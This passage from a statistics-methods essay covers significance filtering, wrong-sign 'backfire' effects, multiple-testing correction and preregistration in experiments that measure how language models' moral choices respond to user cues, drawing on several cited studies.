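Using a significance threshold is a form of selection, because only large measured shifts pass it. In the billing experiment, with 100 runs per version and a standard error of 6.5 points, a measured shift must be about 13 points or more to be significant. A true shift of 5 points can therefore pass only if chance makes the measured shift much larger.

| True shift (points) | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant results (points) | Significant results with the wrong sign |
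|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15 | 33% |
| 5 | 12% | 16 | 3% |
| 10 | 33% | 17 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 63% | 19 | Almost none |

The significant results look much the same whether the true shift is 1 point or 15. If researchers published only significant results from experiments of this size, readers would have almost no idea how strongly models respond to hardship. Lowering the significance threshold removes many false findings but leaves the remaining estimates even more exaggerated, because an estimate must be larger to count as significant.

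Estimates with the wrong sign need particular care in moral experiments, because a reversed effect makes an interesting story. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, ICML, 2026) reports many such reversals. In its main task, models chose which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old ones. Each choice came with no cue, a cue favouring one group, or the same cue favouring the other. The cues included a stated preference ("I personally would prefer to save" one group), a survey result and a set of biased examples.

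They tested 700 effects in this task, covering five models with and without reasoning, five pairs of groups, seven cues and two directions. At an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 for each test, 475 effects were significant, and 84 of those (17.7 per cent) were *backfires*, their term for significant effects that go against the cue. If none of the 700 effects had been real, about 17 would have been significant in the wrong direction, so chance could account for perhaps a fifth of the backfires.

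The backfires are also unlikely to be sampling errors, because their frequency differed so much between models and between benchmarks. In GPT-5.2 without reasoning, 75 per cent of the significant effects were backfires, while DeepSeek V3.2 had almost none. On a benchmark of everyday dilemmas, where the cues named values such as honesty instead of groups, only 0.2 per cent of significant effects were backfires.

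The best evidence for an effect comes from repeating the test with new wordings. GPT-5.2 saved the young group in 57 per cent of runs without a cue, and in 70 per cent when the user expressed a preference for saving the old. Blandfort and colleagues reworded that cue in ten ways, using changes such as capital letters, typing errors and the passive voice, and the rate stayed between 63 and 78 per cent. This consistency makes the backfire far more credible than a smaller p-value would have.

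They did apply Benjamini–Hochberg to another result. *Asymmetry* means that a model yields more to a cue in one direction than to the matching cue in the other. Among conditions where the model showed no detectable preference without a cue, the numbers with significant asymmetry were:

| Task | Conditions | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to save | 135 | 60 (44%) | 58 (43%) |
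| Questions about social stereotypes | 28 | 11 (39%) | 8 (29%) |
| Everyday dilemmas | 147 | 13 (9%) | 5 (3%) |

The correction removes little in the first task because the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff is higher when many p-values are small. In the everyday dilemmas, about seven of the 147 tests would be significant by chance, so much of the 9 per cent that were significant before correction may be false positives. The paper's summary figure of roughly 40 per cent for the first two tasks holds after correction only in the first.

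Another kind of selection affects this table, because Blandfort and colleagues used the same uncued runs to decide which conditions were neutral and to measure the asymmetry. A model with a slight preference that happened to look neutral in those runs would seem to respond unevenly to the two cues. The effect is probably small, since repeating the uncued runs of the first task changed the rates by only 1.1 points on average. Using the repeated runs as the baseline would remove this effect.

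### Choices made after seeing the data

An investigator can also run many tests on a single shift. Three temperatures, four answer forms, three rules for extracting answers and five wordings give 3 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 180 ways to measure the effect of hardship in one model. These tests overlap, so they aren't independent. But even if they were equivalent to only ten independent tests, an investigator who tried them all would have a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one significant result when hardship had no effect.

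This can happen without any intent to deceive. An investigator who sees a puzzling result at temperature 0 may reasonably switch to temperature 1, but would not have switched if the first result had made sense. The investigator ran only two analyses, but the data influenced which one the paper reports.

Using the results to decide when to stop collecting data also raises the false-positive rate. Runs are easy to add, so investigators may be tempted to collect 100 more when a result just misses significance. Testing after each of five equal batches and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gives a false-positive rate of about 14 per cent.

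Khan and colleagues studied this flexibility in tests of cultural values. In one experiment, models judged 600 pairs of job-application letters that differed in cultural tone. The researchers varied whether the model compared the letters or rated them separately, whether it had to give reasons, how many points the scale had, and whether the setting involved a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. They concluded that minor choices of method can change the result, and that selective evidence can give an incomplete picture of a model. Their case study was the ranking of lives by country described earlier.

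### Plans, fresh cases and full reporting

*Preregistration* means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. For the billing experiment, the plan would fix the model version, settings, wordings, extraction rule, number of runs and main comparison. Elkins and Chun fixed their limits of 0.2 and 0.5 before the analysis, which stopped them from choosing limits that made the models look worse. Fixing the limits early could not correct the noise in the index itself, since an investigator can also preregister a biased measure.

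Preregistration is also easier to evade with language models than with people. An investigator can run the experiment in an afternoon, write the plan that evening and run the experiment again the next day as if for the first time. A test on a model released after the plan's date would be much more convincing.

Held-out cases give similar protection and leave room for exploration. The investigator tries all 180 analyses on ten cases, picks one, and applies it once to cases that played no part in the choice. Rerunning the first ten cases would not be enough, because the chosen analysis may suit something peculiar to them. Huang did a version of this, making a blinded prediction for ten new dilemmas in one configuration.

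The remaining option is to report every analysis. If the 180 measured shifts have a median of 12 points and 170 of them are positive, the choice of method hardly affects the conclusion. If they range from −20 to +40, no single shift should be presented as the main result. To test the whole set, the investigator can apply the sign-flip test to the median of the 180 shifts, reversing the sign of a case's shift in every analysis together to account for the overlap between analyses.

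A drawback of reporting every analysis is that bad ones count as much as good ones. An extraction rule that fails on half the replies shouldn't get the same weight as one that works on nearly all of them. The investigator should drop rules that fail this often before looking at the shifts, and report having done so.

### What would settle the dispute

Data cannot settle part of this disagreement, because it is about how bad false alarms are compared with misses. A company screening for dangerous behaviour may accept ten false alarms to avoid one miss, but a researcher who wants to announce that models ignore suffering should not.

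An experiment could settle which method is most accurate, and language models allow one that is seldom possible with people. An investigator could take 200 combinations of model, case and consideration, run each version 50 times, and apply all three methods to the results. Running each version 2,000 more times would then measure most shifts to within about 3 points. Against those measurements, the investigator could count each method's false findings, missed shifts, wrong signs and errors in size. The 800,000 extra runs are fewer than Huang collected. Some of the 200 combinations should compare a prompt with itself, so that the true shift is known to be zero.

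If the true shifts cluster around a common average, the hierarchical model should do better on almost every measure. If nearly all are close to zero and a few are large, a model that assumes a single bell curve will shrink the large ones too much, and Benjamini–Hochberg will find more of them. Unadjusted contrasts are justified only if investigators can predict, before the first run, which 20 shifts will be largest. If most of the shifts they name turn out to be real, their unadjusted results can be trusted. If the named shifts do no better than 20 picked at random, the results still need a correction.
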